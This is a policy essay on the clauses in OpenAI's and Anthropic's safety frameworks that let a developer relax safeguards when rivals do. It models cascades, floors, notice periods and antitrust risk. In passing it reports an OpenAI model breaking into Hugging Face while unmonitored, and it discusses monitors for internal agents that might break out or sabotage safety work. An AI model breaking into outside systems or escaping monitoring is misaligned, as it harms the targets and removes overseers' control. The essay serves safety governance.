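B could also ignore any apparent gap smaller than its measurement error. If both companies have full safeguards and each overstates the other's relaxation by 0.1, neither responds, and the ten-quarter slide under full matching never begins. But a real relaxation of 0.2 would look like 0.3 and exceed the threshold, and if B then matched the whole 0.3, the slide would begin.

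Subtracting the error from every reading is safer. B would read 0.3, subtract 0.1 and respond to the remaining 0.2. This is the margin rule with the margin set to the measurement error, and B can combine it with partial matching so that any leftover error doesn't build up. If A and B each subtract most of the error but still overstate the other's relaxation by 0.05, a matching rate of 0.75 means both settle at a relaxation of 0.15. That rate is also high enough to deter A when B uses the outside check.

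The allowance this creates could become a way to dismantle safeguards in small steps, which strategists call salami tactics. If B compared A's level each quarter with the quarter before, A could give up 0.1 every time without a response and have nothing left after ten quarters. B has to measure from the level A originally promised:

> We will reduce a safeguard by no more than three-quarters of the reduction that an independent evaluator has confirmed in the rival's equivalent safeguard. The evaluator will measure the rival's reduction from the level the rival first committed to and subtract the margin of error from the result.

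A partial response is simple to apply if the safeguard is a filter and the evaluator measures how many hours an expert needs to defeat it. When a rival's filter falls from 40 hours to 20, the developer could let its own fall from 40 to 25, before any allowance for error. But protection doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to hours. An attacker with 30 hours would fail against the original filter and succeed against the reduced one, so a partial response could still allow all the harm that attacker would cause.

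### What "comparable" and "more protective" could mean

All these rules assume that someone can place two companies' safeguards on one scale. Section 4.3 requires OpenAI to do this twice, first to find that the rival lacks "comparable" safeguards and then to keep its own "more protective" than the rival's. The section doesn't define either term, and their meaning would vary with the kind of safeguard.

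Protections against misuse are the easiest to compare because testers can attack them. OpenAI lists several possible ways to measure them in an appendix to its framework, including how much effort an attack takes, how quickly the company fixes a newly discovered jailbreak, and how many accounts testers can open before the company notices. But it also allows a developer to protect against misuse in different ways, by making the model resist harmful requests, using monitors to catch the people who make them, or restricting access to people it trusts.

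Suppose one company lets anyone sign up but has a filter that takes 40 hours to defeat. Another has a 10-hour filter but sells only to customers whose identity it has checked. The second company is probably better protected against an anonymous extremist, while the first is better protected against someone who has stolen a legitimate customer's account. Neither is better protected overall, so each could honestly accuse the other of being less careful.

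The rival's model matters too, because the same filter offers less protection on a more capable system. In April 2025, OpenAI had not yet specified what safeguards a Critical model needed, and it promised to halt development until it had. It therefore had no standard at that level for judging whether a rival's safeguards were comparable. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, in September 2026 Astra became the first model the company placed at the Critical level, for cybersecurity, and it required stronger safeguards. A rival with a model as capable as Astra would now fall short if it had only the protections OpenAI used for earlier models.

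Security against theft is harder to rank. OpenAI's appendix lists practices such as giving staff only the access they need and requiring several people to approve critical changes. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that nobody can judge a company's level of security from principles like these. It recommends that companies instead say which attackers they plan to resist and report specific attacks that competent testers tried without success. Two companies could then be comparable if both could withstand the same kind of attacker. Counting their controls would mislead, because a thief needs only one gap.

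Comparing how companies monitor their internal models would require several measures. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a new OpenAI system that checks every token, or piece of text, that a model processes. The system aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity and adds about 20% to computing costs. The alert delay is useful for comparing companies, but the cost is not, because a rival might catch more with a cheaper monitor.

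Which models a company monitors matters even more. OpenAI was not running this monitoring on the model that broke into Hugging Face because, its chief scientist said, it had underestimated what the model could do. An outsider who compared only the two companies' monitoring tools would miss this gap. OpenAI's appendix suggests a better test, in which testers train a hostile agent or pretend to be one and see whether the monitors catch it. An evaluator could run the same test at two companies and compare the share of harmful actions each company's monitors caught.

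Mowshowitz proposes a stricter definition in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. The developer that relaxes should have a model no more capable than the rival's, and its protections should be "a clear superset" of the rival's, as judged by a trusted third party. This test doesn't require a common scale for comparing protections. If OpenAI had refusal training, monitoring and identity checks and the rival had only refusal training, OpenAI could drop monitoring or identity checks, but not both. Two companies could not each have a clear superset of the other's protections, so they could not both be right in calling the other reckless.

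The superset test would often block a relaxation, because when companies take different approaches, one company's protections rarely include all of another's. That seems acceptable for a clause meant for rare cases. The third party would have to compare how strong the protections are as well as whether they exist, or a company could pass the test with a long list of weak measures.

A drafter must also decide whether to compare safeguards one kind at a time or all together. Section 4.3 limits an adjustment to the capability area where the rival fell short, but not to the same kind of safeguard. If a rival released a biology model without filters, the wording could let OpenAI weaken its protections against the theft of its own biology models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, already divides safeguards by stage into research, internal use and public release.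 A clause could do the same, so that a rival's failure at one stage would not excuse a relaxation at another.

### The criticism of OpenAI's clause

Critics objected to the clause as soon as OpenAI published it. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote OpenAI's statement that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats to human survival, told them that "the race to the bottom is speeding up". Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of OpenAI, thought the line signaled that such a race was coming and showed that competitive pressure, not safety, governed the company's decisions.

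The quoted line could describe any of the four responses, including dropping the requirement. Section 4.3 is narrower because of its conditions. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, and says it does so to avoid a race to the bottom.

That promise is a partial answer to Tegmark. If two companies followed it and judged each other accurately, each would have to keep its safeguards above the other's, and both would rise until they met the whole requirement. But the promise protects against misjudgement only if the margin is large enough, and OpenAI has not committed to any size. OpenAI also chooses what information it shares to support its claim.

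An adjustment must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, but OpenAI sets the bar for severe harm so high that a change that made an attack with a hundred deaths more likely might pass. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet Californian and European rules, partly closes this gap by covering incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. If the remaining risk is too high, OpenAI does not deploy the model without further protections, and this rule makes no exception for what rivals do.

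Some critics of OpenAI defended the clause. The LessWrong post calls the section on marginal risk good, although its author doesn't trust OpenAI to stay more protective than the other developer. The post argues that a public promise to do so and to share supporting information is still better than the alternative, and that the clause could make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. That is a benefit if the company would otherwise relax them without saying so, as it could under section 4.2.

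Mowshowitz thinks the clause gives good incentives if everyone can agree on what counts as a dangerous capability, but he would require OpenAI to name the rival and explain what the rival had done. He mainly worries that OpenAI could use the conduct of a rival that was well behind as an excuse to relax its own safeguards. A weak model without safeguards adds little danger, so it would not make OpenAI's protections on a much stronger model pointless. Section 4.3 excludes rivals below the High threshold, but a rival could be just above it while OpenAI was far beyond it.

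None of the conditions addresses Marcus's other complaint, that nothing OpenAI says about safety is "carved in stone". OpenAI's leadership can revise the framework. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, and The Next Web reported that outside organisations would take part. Those organisations could ask OpenAI to state the size of its margin and name someone outside the company to measure it.

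## Safeguards that no trigger can relax

A floor is the set of safeguards that a developer keeps whatever its rivals do. Section 4.3 of OpenAI's framework sets no floor. OpenAI promises to keep its safeguards stronger than those of the rival it responds to, but if that rival had almost none, OpenAI could weaken its own nearly as far, provided it judged that the overall risk did not meaningfully increase.

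### What a floor does to a cascade and to a threat

In the earlier example, two companies each underrated the other's safeguards by 0.2 and promised almost no margin, so they took turns lowering their own until none were left. The next table shows the same example with a floor on both companies' safeguards.

| Floor | B's first move | A | B | A | B | Points each earns per quarter at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
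| None | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.4 |

The companies still misjudge each other, but those errors can't lower safeguards below the floor. Drafters can set a floor without estimating the measurement error, which they would need to do for a margin or a matching rate.

B's floor also limits how much B can hurt A. Suppose A has no floor and permanently drops all its safeguards, while B follows tit for tat down to its floor. A would have earned 30 points by keeping its safeguards.

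| B's floor | A's loss per quarter from B's response | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 14 | 8 |
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 24.8 | 2.6 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 39.2 | −4.6 |

A floor of 0.3 still deters A from relaxing its safeguards. With a floor of 0.7, A loses from any relaxation smaller than 0.54 but gains from any larger one, so B's clause deters only the smaller breaches.

The highest floor that still deters a complete relaxation is 0.44, the same as the limit on forgiveness, because both measure how much of the response B can give up. With the outside check described earlier, the limit falls to 0.31, so a floor of 0.3 only just works. If B copies only three-quarters of a rival's relaxation, a floor of up to 0.25 changes nothing, because B would not go below 0.25 anyway.

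These limits apply only if A lacks the floor. If both companies keep at least 0.7, A can breach by at most 0.3, which gains it 0.6 points and loses it 1.08. A high floor is therefore much safer for a developer whose rivals share it, which is a strong argument for putting floors into law.

### Four tests for what belongs in the floor

A drafter can also choose safeguards that protect the public a great deal but matter little to rivals. Suppose the floor holds 70% of B's protection, but relaxing those safeguards would account for only 30% of the damage B could do to A. B could still cost A 2.8 points a quarter, as much as it could with a floor of 0.3 in the table above. Four questions help to find such safeguards:

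1. Does the danger outlast the lapse? A developer can switch a filter back on, but it can't recover weights that a thief has copied or that it has published itself. A mistaken response that costs 4 points for one quarter is a setback. If it costs 4 points in every quarter from then on, the loss is worth 40 points, more than everything the companies expect to earn by behaving well.
2. Does the harm fall mainly on outsiders? The victims of an attack have no say in the contest between A and B, and A loses little business when they suffer, so the threat barely deters it.
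3. Does the safeguard cost little competitive speed? If so, B gains little by dropping it and takes few customers from A.
4. Does the developer need the safeguard to notice that something has gone wrong? Without it, B can't date its own lapses, disclose them or prove that it is still more protective than A.

A safeguard belongs in the floor, even if it is expensive, when its loss is permanent or would hide other failures, because the rest of the clause depends on being able to detect and reverse mistakes. The questions about outsiders and speed help decide the remaining cases.

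The first question should be read narrowly, to mean whether the exposure continues after the safeguard is restored. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the severe harms it could cause would be felt immediately or could not be remedied, so a floor that covered every safeguard against irreversible harm would cover everything in section 4.3 and leave nothing to relax.

| Safeguard | Danger outlasts the lapse | Harm falls mainly on outsiders | Costs little speed | Needed to notice trouble |
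|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of model weights | Yes | Largely | Current controls do; defences against states do not | Partly, through access logs |
| Protection against help with biological weapons | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Monitoring of internal AI agents | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Testing before release | Only if the public can download the model | Largely | Quick tests do; laboratory studies do not | Yes |

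Weight security is the clearest candidate for the floor. Anthropic found that it could meet ASL-3, the set of protections against misuse and theft that it now uses, alone and at reasonable cost. But the research organisation RAND has described its top standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible". A floor can therefore include the present controls but not protections that no company has yet built.

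A rival's carelessness is also a poor reason to relax security. Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations base the level of security on the strongest thieves not bound by a credible safety regime. A rival that abandons such a regime becomes another potential thief, which calls for more security.

Protection against biological misuse is the hardest case, because B's filter prevents little if a rival's model already gives an attacker the same help. But the rival may fix its model next month, and B can't take back any help its own model gave in the meantime. Relaxing the filter would also put little pressure on the rival. The argument for an exception is much stronger if the rival has published the weights of an equally capable model, because nobody can withdraw those. Even then, the exception should cover only the kinds of help that the published model gives.

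OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company's new system for monitoring internal agents adds 20% overhead, though this varies widely between workloads. Monitoring belongs in the floor anyway, because it is how a company learns that its own agents have broken out. A rival's unwatched agents don't make B's any safer, so there is no marginal argument for dropping it. To limit the overhead, the drafter could apply the requirement only to agents that use tools and are above a certain capability. OpenAI already does something similar, requiring the new monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol.

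Testing tells a company which of its other safeguards it needs. OpenAI distinguishes automated tests, which it runs on every covered model, from "deep dives" such as expert attacks and laboratory trials. The automated tests are cheap enough for a floor, but they settle less than they used to. Anthropic reports that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, although the tests don't prove that it is high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. A floor of quick tests therefore needs a rule for unclear results. Both companies have sometimes applied the stricter safeguards when they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold, and a drafter could make this compulsory:

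> Whatever other developers do, we will keep our protections for model weights, our protections against help with biological weapons, and our monitoring of tool-using AI agents at least as strong as they are on the date of this policy. We will test every model for dangerous capabilities before release. If the tests cannot rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, we will treat the model as having crossed it.

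Setting the floor at the level of safeguards on a given date is simple, but the drafter would have to raise it as models improve, or define it by the attackers the safeguards must withstand.

### What Anthropic keeps whatever others do

Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry differ more as the danger rises.

| Danger | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for all developers |
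|---|---|---|
| Help for people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that misuse or theft would not make catastrophe significantly more likely |
| Help for well-resourced teams to make new ones | Protections at least as strong, covering more uses | The same argument at a higher standard, probably with security that can resist state-backed thieves |
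| AI systems that could sabotage safety work | Report their abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that they will not cause irreversible sabotage |
| Automated AI research | Ambitious security projects, records of all critical development work, alignment checks, attacks on its own safeguards, and reports with outside review | A strong argument covering state-backed users, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

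Anthropic's minimum commitments on known weapons are fairly concrete. It promises that the programs screening its models' conversations will be at least as robust as the first version of its Constitutional Classifiers, and it lists controls on trusted users and payments to outsiders who find weaknesses. On sabotage, it mainly promises to report on the problem. It expects to meet the recommended standard but does not guarantee that it will.

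The row on automated research matters most now because Anthropic told investors in November that it had met that threshold. Many of the measures in this row come from its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that the company says are not hard commitments. Anthropic says it will try not to weaken goals merely because it can't reach them.

Anthropic could have made more commitments that no trigger can relax, with little sacrifice. GovAI suggests minimum staffing or spending for the safety goals, and board approval before the company deploys models above a certain capability level. A rival's conduct would do little to justify dropping either requirement.

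### Whether section 4.3 can override OpenAI's halt

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to a floor is its promise to halt development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards for them.

A reader could think section 4.3 overrides the halt, because its trigger includes rivals' Critical systems and it makes no exception for the halt. OpenAI might argue that stopping work is simply the strictest safeguard.

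The opposite reading fits the text better. Section 4.3 compares a rival's safeguards with the ones OpenAI has "committed to", but the halt applies because OpenAI has not yet specified any, so there is nothing to adjust. Section 4.4 adds that models at this level need extra safeguards during development and "extreme caution". But OpenAI can itself end the halt by specifying the safeguards, and section 4.3 would then apply to them like any others. To set a real floor, a drafter would need to add a sentence stating that no competitor's conduct can shorten the halt or lower the standard that ends it.

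OpenAI's first use of the rule did not test this question. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It listed stricter controls and paused the internal activities that did not yet meet them, while other work on the model continued.

OpenAI had promised in the framework to update it before any model reached the Critical level. Eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). When OpenAI cleared Astra for release in September, it relied on the strength of the model's own safeguards, not on what rivals had done.

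### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to the state. GovAI notes that the law also requires quarterly reports on catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act also requires published frameworks. Neither law specifies how strong a filter must be or how long testing must last.

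The European Union's Code of Practice goes further. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. Signatories agree to go ahead with a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI applies this commitment through the deployment rule in its Frontier Governance Framework. Each company decides for itself what level of risk is acceptable, so the Code requires every signatory to have a limit but doesn't set that limit.

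These rules mostly guarantee that other people can notice when something goes wrong. They do less to prevent harm, and a company could satisfy them while lowering many of its safeguards. They come closest to setting a fixed minimum on weight security. OpenAI's governance framework lists encryption, logging and approval by several people among its protections for unreleased weights, but only as examples of what it does.

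SB 53 could still make a voluntary floor enforceable, because California could penalise a developer for going below a floor written into the framework it publishes under the law. But both companies comply with the law through frameworks separate from the documents that contain their competitor clauses. Moving the floor into the SB 53 framework would be an easy way to strengthen it, although the company could still amend that framework if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

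A shared minimum would also solve the deterrence problem, since no rival could fall far below the others. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They went beyond a shared minimum and asked the US government to support international tools for pacing development. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a starting point for safety standards that developers would share.

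### Would everyone settle at the floor?

A published minimum shows rivals and investors how little a company can get away with. GovAI similarly worries that the many companies that modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's may use its February 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, without adding the new reports and roadmap that Anthropic did.

Whether companies settle at the floor depends mainly on where they start. Suppose A and B share a floor of 0.7. If each promises full safeguards unless the other relaxes, both earn 3 points a quarter and the floor matters only after a breach or a mistake. If each promises 0.7 and will do more only once the other does, both can stay at 0.7 indefinitely without breaking a promise. They then earn 2.4 points a quarter, worth 24 in total instead of 30.

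Anthropic moved from the first arrangement toward the second. As GovAI describes it, the old policy started from a high level of safeguards that Anthropic could lower if competitors did not match it. The new policy starts lower and rises only under the conditions in Appendix A. The floor didn't cause this change, and Anthropic could have kept both a floor and a higher default.

Companies sometimes exceed their minimum. Anthropic says that some competitors introduced filters against biological weapons similar to its own. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI strengthened Astra's safeguards because the model was more dangerous, so this is weak evidence of what it would do if a careless rival were taking its customers.

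### Would the promise survive pressure?

The other objection is that a company will rewrite its floor as soon as keeping it hurts. If B has permanently dropped all its safeguards, A earns −0.4 points a quarter by staying at a floor of 0.7 and would earn 1 by abandoning it. The gain from abandoning a floor is 2 points times its height, so it is 1.4 points a quarter here and only 0.6 with a floor of 0.3. A high floor is therefore harder to keep, as well as being a weaker deterrent.

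Anthropic's pause commitment is the obvious precedent. From 2023, the company described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Anthropic repeated this language in version 2.2 in May 2025 but removed it in version 3 nine months later, along with the implication that the company would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

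Anthropic gave three reasons. Its tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened its case that others should act. The political climate had turned against regulation. And some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone. Anthropic could have defined those safeguards loosely enough to comply easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

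People disagree about how much the promise was worth. Anthropic could always revise its policy, as *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* stresses. The original version also allowed it to loosen restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe, and version 2 widened this exception in the footnote about rivals. GovAI had already thought a pause unlikely. It still regrets the change, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. A report that admits high risk while defending deployment will attract much less attention. On balance, GovAI prefers an honest policy to a commitment that Anthropic would not have kept.

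Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections, which were already running at a reasonable cost, and withdrew promises about future safeguards that it did not know how to build. This suggests that a floor lasts longer if it consists of measures the company already has. However, this is only one case, and Anthropic had little reason to abandon protections it could afford.

The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause. A floor that applies to every model avoids this incentive. A floor that applies only above a threshold can end up covering fewer models if the company redefines the threshold. Anthropic revised its policy four more times between April and July 2026. Version 3.4 narrowed the automated research threshold so that a company making steady overall progress would not meet it, even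 if its progress would have been far slower without AI.

Anthropic's board must approve any change to the policy, but it only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk also needs the Trust's approval. Anthropic therefore needs fewer approvals to rewrite its floor than to justify one decision by pointing to its rivals. A drafter could correct this by requiring the Trust's approval for any change that lowers the floor or narrows when it applies.

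## Declaration, justification and notice before relaxing

A developer that has confirmed a trigger can lower any safeguard that is above its floor. Its staff first make the case internally, and someone approves it. The company then publishes its reasons and waits a set period before the relaxation takes effect. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has set a waiting period.

| Step | OpenAI, section 4.3 | Anthropic, marginal risk analysis |
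|---|---|---|
| Internal case | OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm | Experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it |
| Approval | Leadership decides, on the Safety Advisory Group's advice | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, decide; the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve if marginal risk plays a major role |
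| Publication | Acknowledge the adjustment and share information showing that OpenAI remains more protective | Publish a comparison with competitors, its role in the decision, the benefits of continuing, and Anthropic's advocacy |
| Waiting period | None | None |
| Effect | Whenever OpenAI chooses | Whenever Anthropic chooses |

OpenAI could acknowledge an adjustment on the day it takes effect. OpenAI does not say who will receive the supporting information, or when. If it instead takes a rival's model into account in an ordinary deployment decision, it still promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarise or redact that reasoning.

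Anthropic's rules allow some disclosures to come well after the event. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, and if it changes a safeguard described in one report, it will generally disclose the change in the next. A rival might therefore learn of a relaxation almost six months late. When Anthropic decides that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. A new version of the whole policy can take effect on the day Anthropic publishes it.

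The 2024 footnote on rivals committed Anthropic to invest significantly in making the case for US regulation if it lowered its safeguards, which went further than today's duty to describe advocacy. OpenAI's clause has no equivalent. A duty to lobby has some value as a test of sincerity, since a company that asks for binding rules is asking to lose the freedom it just used to lower its safeguards.

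### What a rival can do with the warning

Notice gives the accused rival a chance to disprove a mistaken finding before the other side acts on it. In the earlier example, B's own team was wrong in 180 of its 270 findings. If A disproved two-thirds of those errors during a notice period, 60 wrong findings and 90 correct ones would remain, raising the share that are correct from 33% to 60%. With the outside check, the same rate of rebuttal would raise it only from 90% to 96%, so notice helps more in this example when the evidence is weaker. The evaluator should judge the rebuttals, because B gains by rejecting them.

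A rival that has breached can use the notice period to restore its safeguards, which is the clause's purpose. But promising to cancel the response whenever the rival restores them would be a mistake. Suppose B needs a quarter to confirm a breach and then gives a quarter's notice. A could drop its safeguards for both quarters, restore them just before B acts, and gain 3.8 points without facing a response.

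B could respond anyway, but it would then be lowering its safeguards after the danger from A had gone. OpenAI could hardly justify that under section 4.3, which is based on the rival's lack of safeguards. A better rule would cancel B's response only if A both restores its safeguards and makes up for the lapse, as suggested earlier for longer accidental lapses.

### The price of delay

A notice period, like the time spent confirming a breach, reduces A's loss from the response. Suppose B copies 70% of A's relaxation and normally responds one quarter after the breach. For each point of safeguards that A drops for a quarter, it gains 2 points and loses 4 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 2.52 points. One quarter of notice reduces the loss to 2.27, and two quarters reduce it to 2.04, which is just enough to deter A. Three quarters reduce it to 1.84, so A does better to relax.

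This calculation assumes that B detects every breach. With the outside check, a breach raises the chance of a response by only 80 percentage points, which leaves less time to spare.

| Matching rate | Longest notice that still deters, if B detects every breach | Longest notice with the outside check |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 5.6 quarters | 3.5 quarters |
| 0.8 | 3.5 quarters | 1.3 quarters |
| 0.75 | 2.8 quarters | 0.7 quarters |
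| 0.7 | 2.2 quarters | About a week |
| 0.6 | 0.7 quarters | The response does not deter even without notice |

The clause proposed earlier, with a matching rate of 0.75 and an independent evaluator, could therefore include about two months' notice. The notice period would have to be shorter for a more impatient rival. If A valued each quarter at only 0.8 times the previous one, a matching rate of 0.7 would deter A if the clause required no notice, but not if it required one quarter's notice, even if B detected every breach.

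Long notice also narrows the range for a settlement. At a matching rate of 0.7 with no notice, A could make up for a full quarter's lapse by giving up anywhere from the 2 points it gained to the 2.52 it would otherwise lose. With two quarters of notice, A would give up no more than 2.04.

B also loses by waiting. While A has no safeguards and B keeps all of its own, B forgoes the 1.4 points a quarter it would gain by relaxing to the permitted level. Its managers will therefore want a short notice period, and they can make a good argument for one by pointing to A's impatience.

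The total time from the breach to the response is what matters, so the company can overlap the steps. It could publish the evaluator's finding at once and let the board consider the case during the notice period. Anthropic already does something similar with outside review. It sends the report to reviewers within a week of giving it to the Board and the Trust, and asks for public comments within 30 days. But it does not yet promise to wait for those comments before the Board decides.

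### Rivals who move during the notice

When B announces a relaxation, rivals also learn that its safeguards will stay up for a few more weeks. How much they can exploit this depends on the size of the planned response. Suppose A has relaxed by 0.2 and B announces that it will drop its whole requirement. B's response can't get any larger, so A can drop its remaining safeguards during the notice period and gain another 1.6 points a quarter. If B instead promises to match a share of whatever A does, any further relaxation by A increases B's response. Matching removes the incentive to rush only if the notice is short enough to keep the rate above the deterrence threshold.

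If a third developer, C, has a clause that treats B's announcement as a breach, C can relax its safeguards before B has changed anything, and a cascade can start from a threat that B might have withdrawn. The drafter can rule this out by stating that only an actual relaxation counts as a trigger. C may also decide to launch a less protected product before B does, but that would be an ordinary first breach, which the other developers' clauses should already deter.

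People who want to misuse the model will read the announcement too. The company should disclose which kind of safeguard it will lower and by how much, but it need not explain which questions the filter will stop catching. A short notice clause could read:

> We will publish our reasons, the evaluator's finding and the size of the planned reduction at least 30 days before we lower a safeguard. We will cancel the reduction if the evaluator withdraws its finding, or if the rival restores its safeguard and makes up for the lapse. We will not treat another developer's notice as a breach.

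With a matching rate of three-quarters, the outside check and 30 days' notice, A loses 2.09 points for every 2 it gains. This thin margin disappears if the evaluator takes much longer than three months to reach its finding.

### Making a bluff costly

The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1994 why public threats can be more believable than private ones. In his model of a crisis between two states, a leader who escalates in public and then backs down suffers political damage at home, which he called an audience cost. The damage grows as the crisis goes on. A leader who does not intend to fight therefore has a reason not to make the threat, so a public threat is some evidence that the leader means it.

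AI companies have audiences of this kind, including their employees, customers and regulators, but most of them would be pleased if a company decided to keep its safeguards after all. B could therefore threaten to relax its safeguards, back down, and be praised for restraint. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard raised a related objection to Fearon's theory in 2011. They found hardly any evidence of audience costs in crises since 1945, and argued that the public cares more about the substance of a policy than about whether leaders keep their word.

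Publicity is more useful against a different bluff, in which B falsely claims that a rival has relaxed its safeguards as an excuse to relax its own. Suppose A has kept its safeguards, but B says A has dropped them and relaxes by 0.7, which gains B 1.4 points in a quarter. If outsiders expose half of such claims after B relaxes, B has already gained the 1.4 points, so the penalty for exposure must be at least 2.8 points to make the bluff unprofitable. If they expose half during a notice period, before B relaxes, exposure also prevents the gain, so a penalty of 1.4 points is enough.

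The penalty should fall on false claims. If the public punished B just as harshly for a justified response, B might prefer to keep its safeguards, and A would have less to fear from breaching. Publishing the evaluator's finding helps the public distinguish justified responses from false claims. Naming the rival also helps, because its staff know best whether the accusation is true.

A company's own staff may be its best-informed audience. Anthropic shares its unredacted Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, who can see whether the public version omits anything important. They can report suspected violations anonymously, and Anthropic says its non-disparagement agreements will not prevent people from raising safety concerns. OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, although OpenAI can limit what it shares about highly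 sensitive matters. Neither arrangement requires either company to wait while employees object.

### Stating the condition in advance

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy tested how an audience reacts when a company loosens a commitment. The condition about rivals had previously been in a footnote, which read to Mowshowitz like an emergency exception. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that such an exception is very different from a policy of holding back only if every relevant company does the same, and that a company whose commitment depends on what others do should say so.

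Under the footnote, a rival had to go first, but Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic is now prepared to cross dangerous thresholds before anyone else. He expects this to make other companies less willing to make sacrifices for safety, and worries that citing a worse competitor will become a universal excuse.

Some of the anger came from what employees had said. In an earlier exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic told a critic that the conditions for a pause were very clear and that the critic must not have read the policy. Hubinger has since said he meant that the policy drew clear lines, and that he never claimed Anthropic would not move them. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. GovAI agrees that Anthropic gave this impression and failed to correct it.

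Not all the critics wanted the old promise back. Habryka called it unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted people to hold the company accountable for breaking it. Mowshowitz thanked Anthropic for announcing the change before it needed to use it, which he considered more honest than silently breaking the commitment later.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends the change by arguing that companies know too little about the future to choose binding commitments well, and may end up bound to actions that do not improve safety. He also doubted that using the old exception would have alarmed anyone. Other developers might have learned only that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient.

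GovAI, which also prefers candour, adds that using the old exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was low even when it was not. Anthropic still has that incentive under the new policy, because it can defend a decision with the same argument. The main check is approval by the Board and the Trust.

A condition that rivals overlook deters them no more than an unconditional promise, which a rival can exploit every quarter. The footnote could have deterred only those who had read it and believed that Anthropic would use it. Because the condition was in a footnote, Anthropic also appeared to break a promise when it drew attention to the condition, which damaged its reputation. The drafter should put the condition in the main text beside the promise it limits, with an example of what would trigger it.

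Publicising exceptions also has drawbacks. The company may get less credit for its promises, and regulators may conclude that voluntary commitments will not hold. The evidence from 2026 largely supports that conclusion, and a company that wants regulation has little reason to hide it.

### Antitrust risk

Companies that tell their rivals what they will do next, and on what conditions, also risk breaking competition law. Section 1 of the US Sherman Act bans agreements that restrain trade. A company that writes a safety policy by itself has not made an agreement, and companies are allowed to copy one another's conduct independently. But plaintiffs can try to show that a series of public statements amounts to an agreement.

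On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that the companies had violated antitrust laws. Six days earlier, Anthropic's Amodei had called on the industry to improve its models more slowly, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the leaders of the other three companies publicly agreed with him the same day. The plaintiffs say that a slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent paying subscribers across the country.

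According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the complaint contains no internal documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and describe the deal as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the work need not wait for one. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew the risk, and the decision to go ahead as proof of intent.

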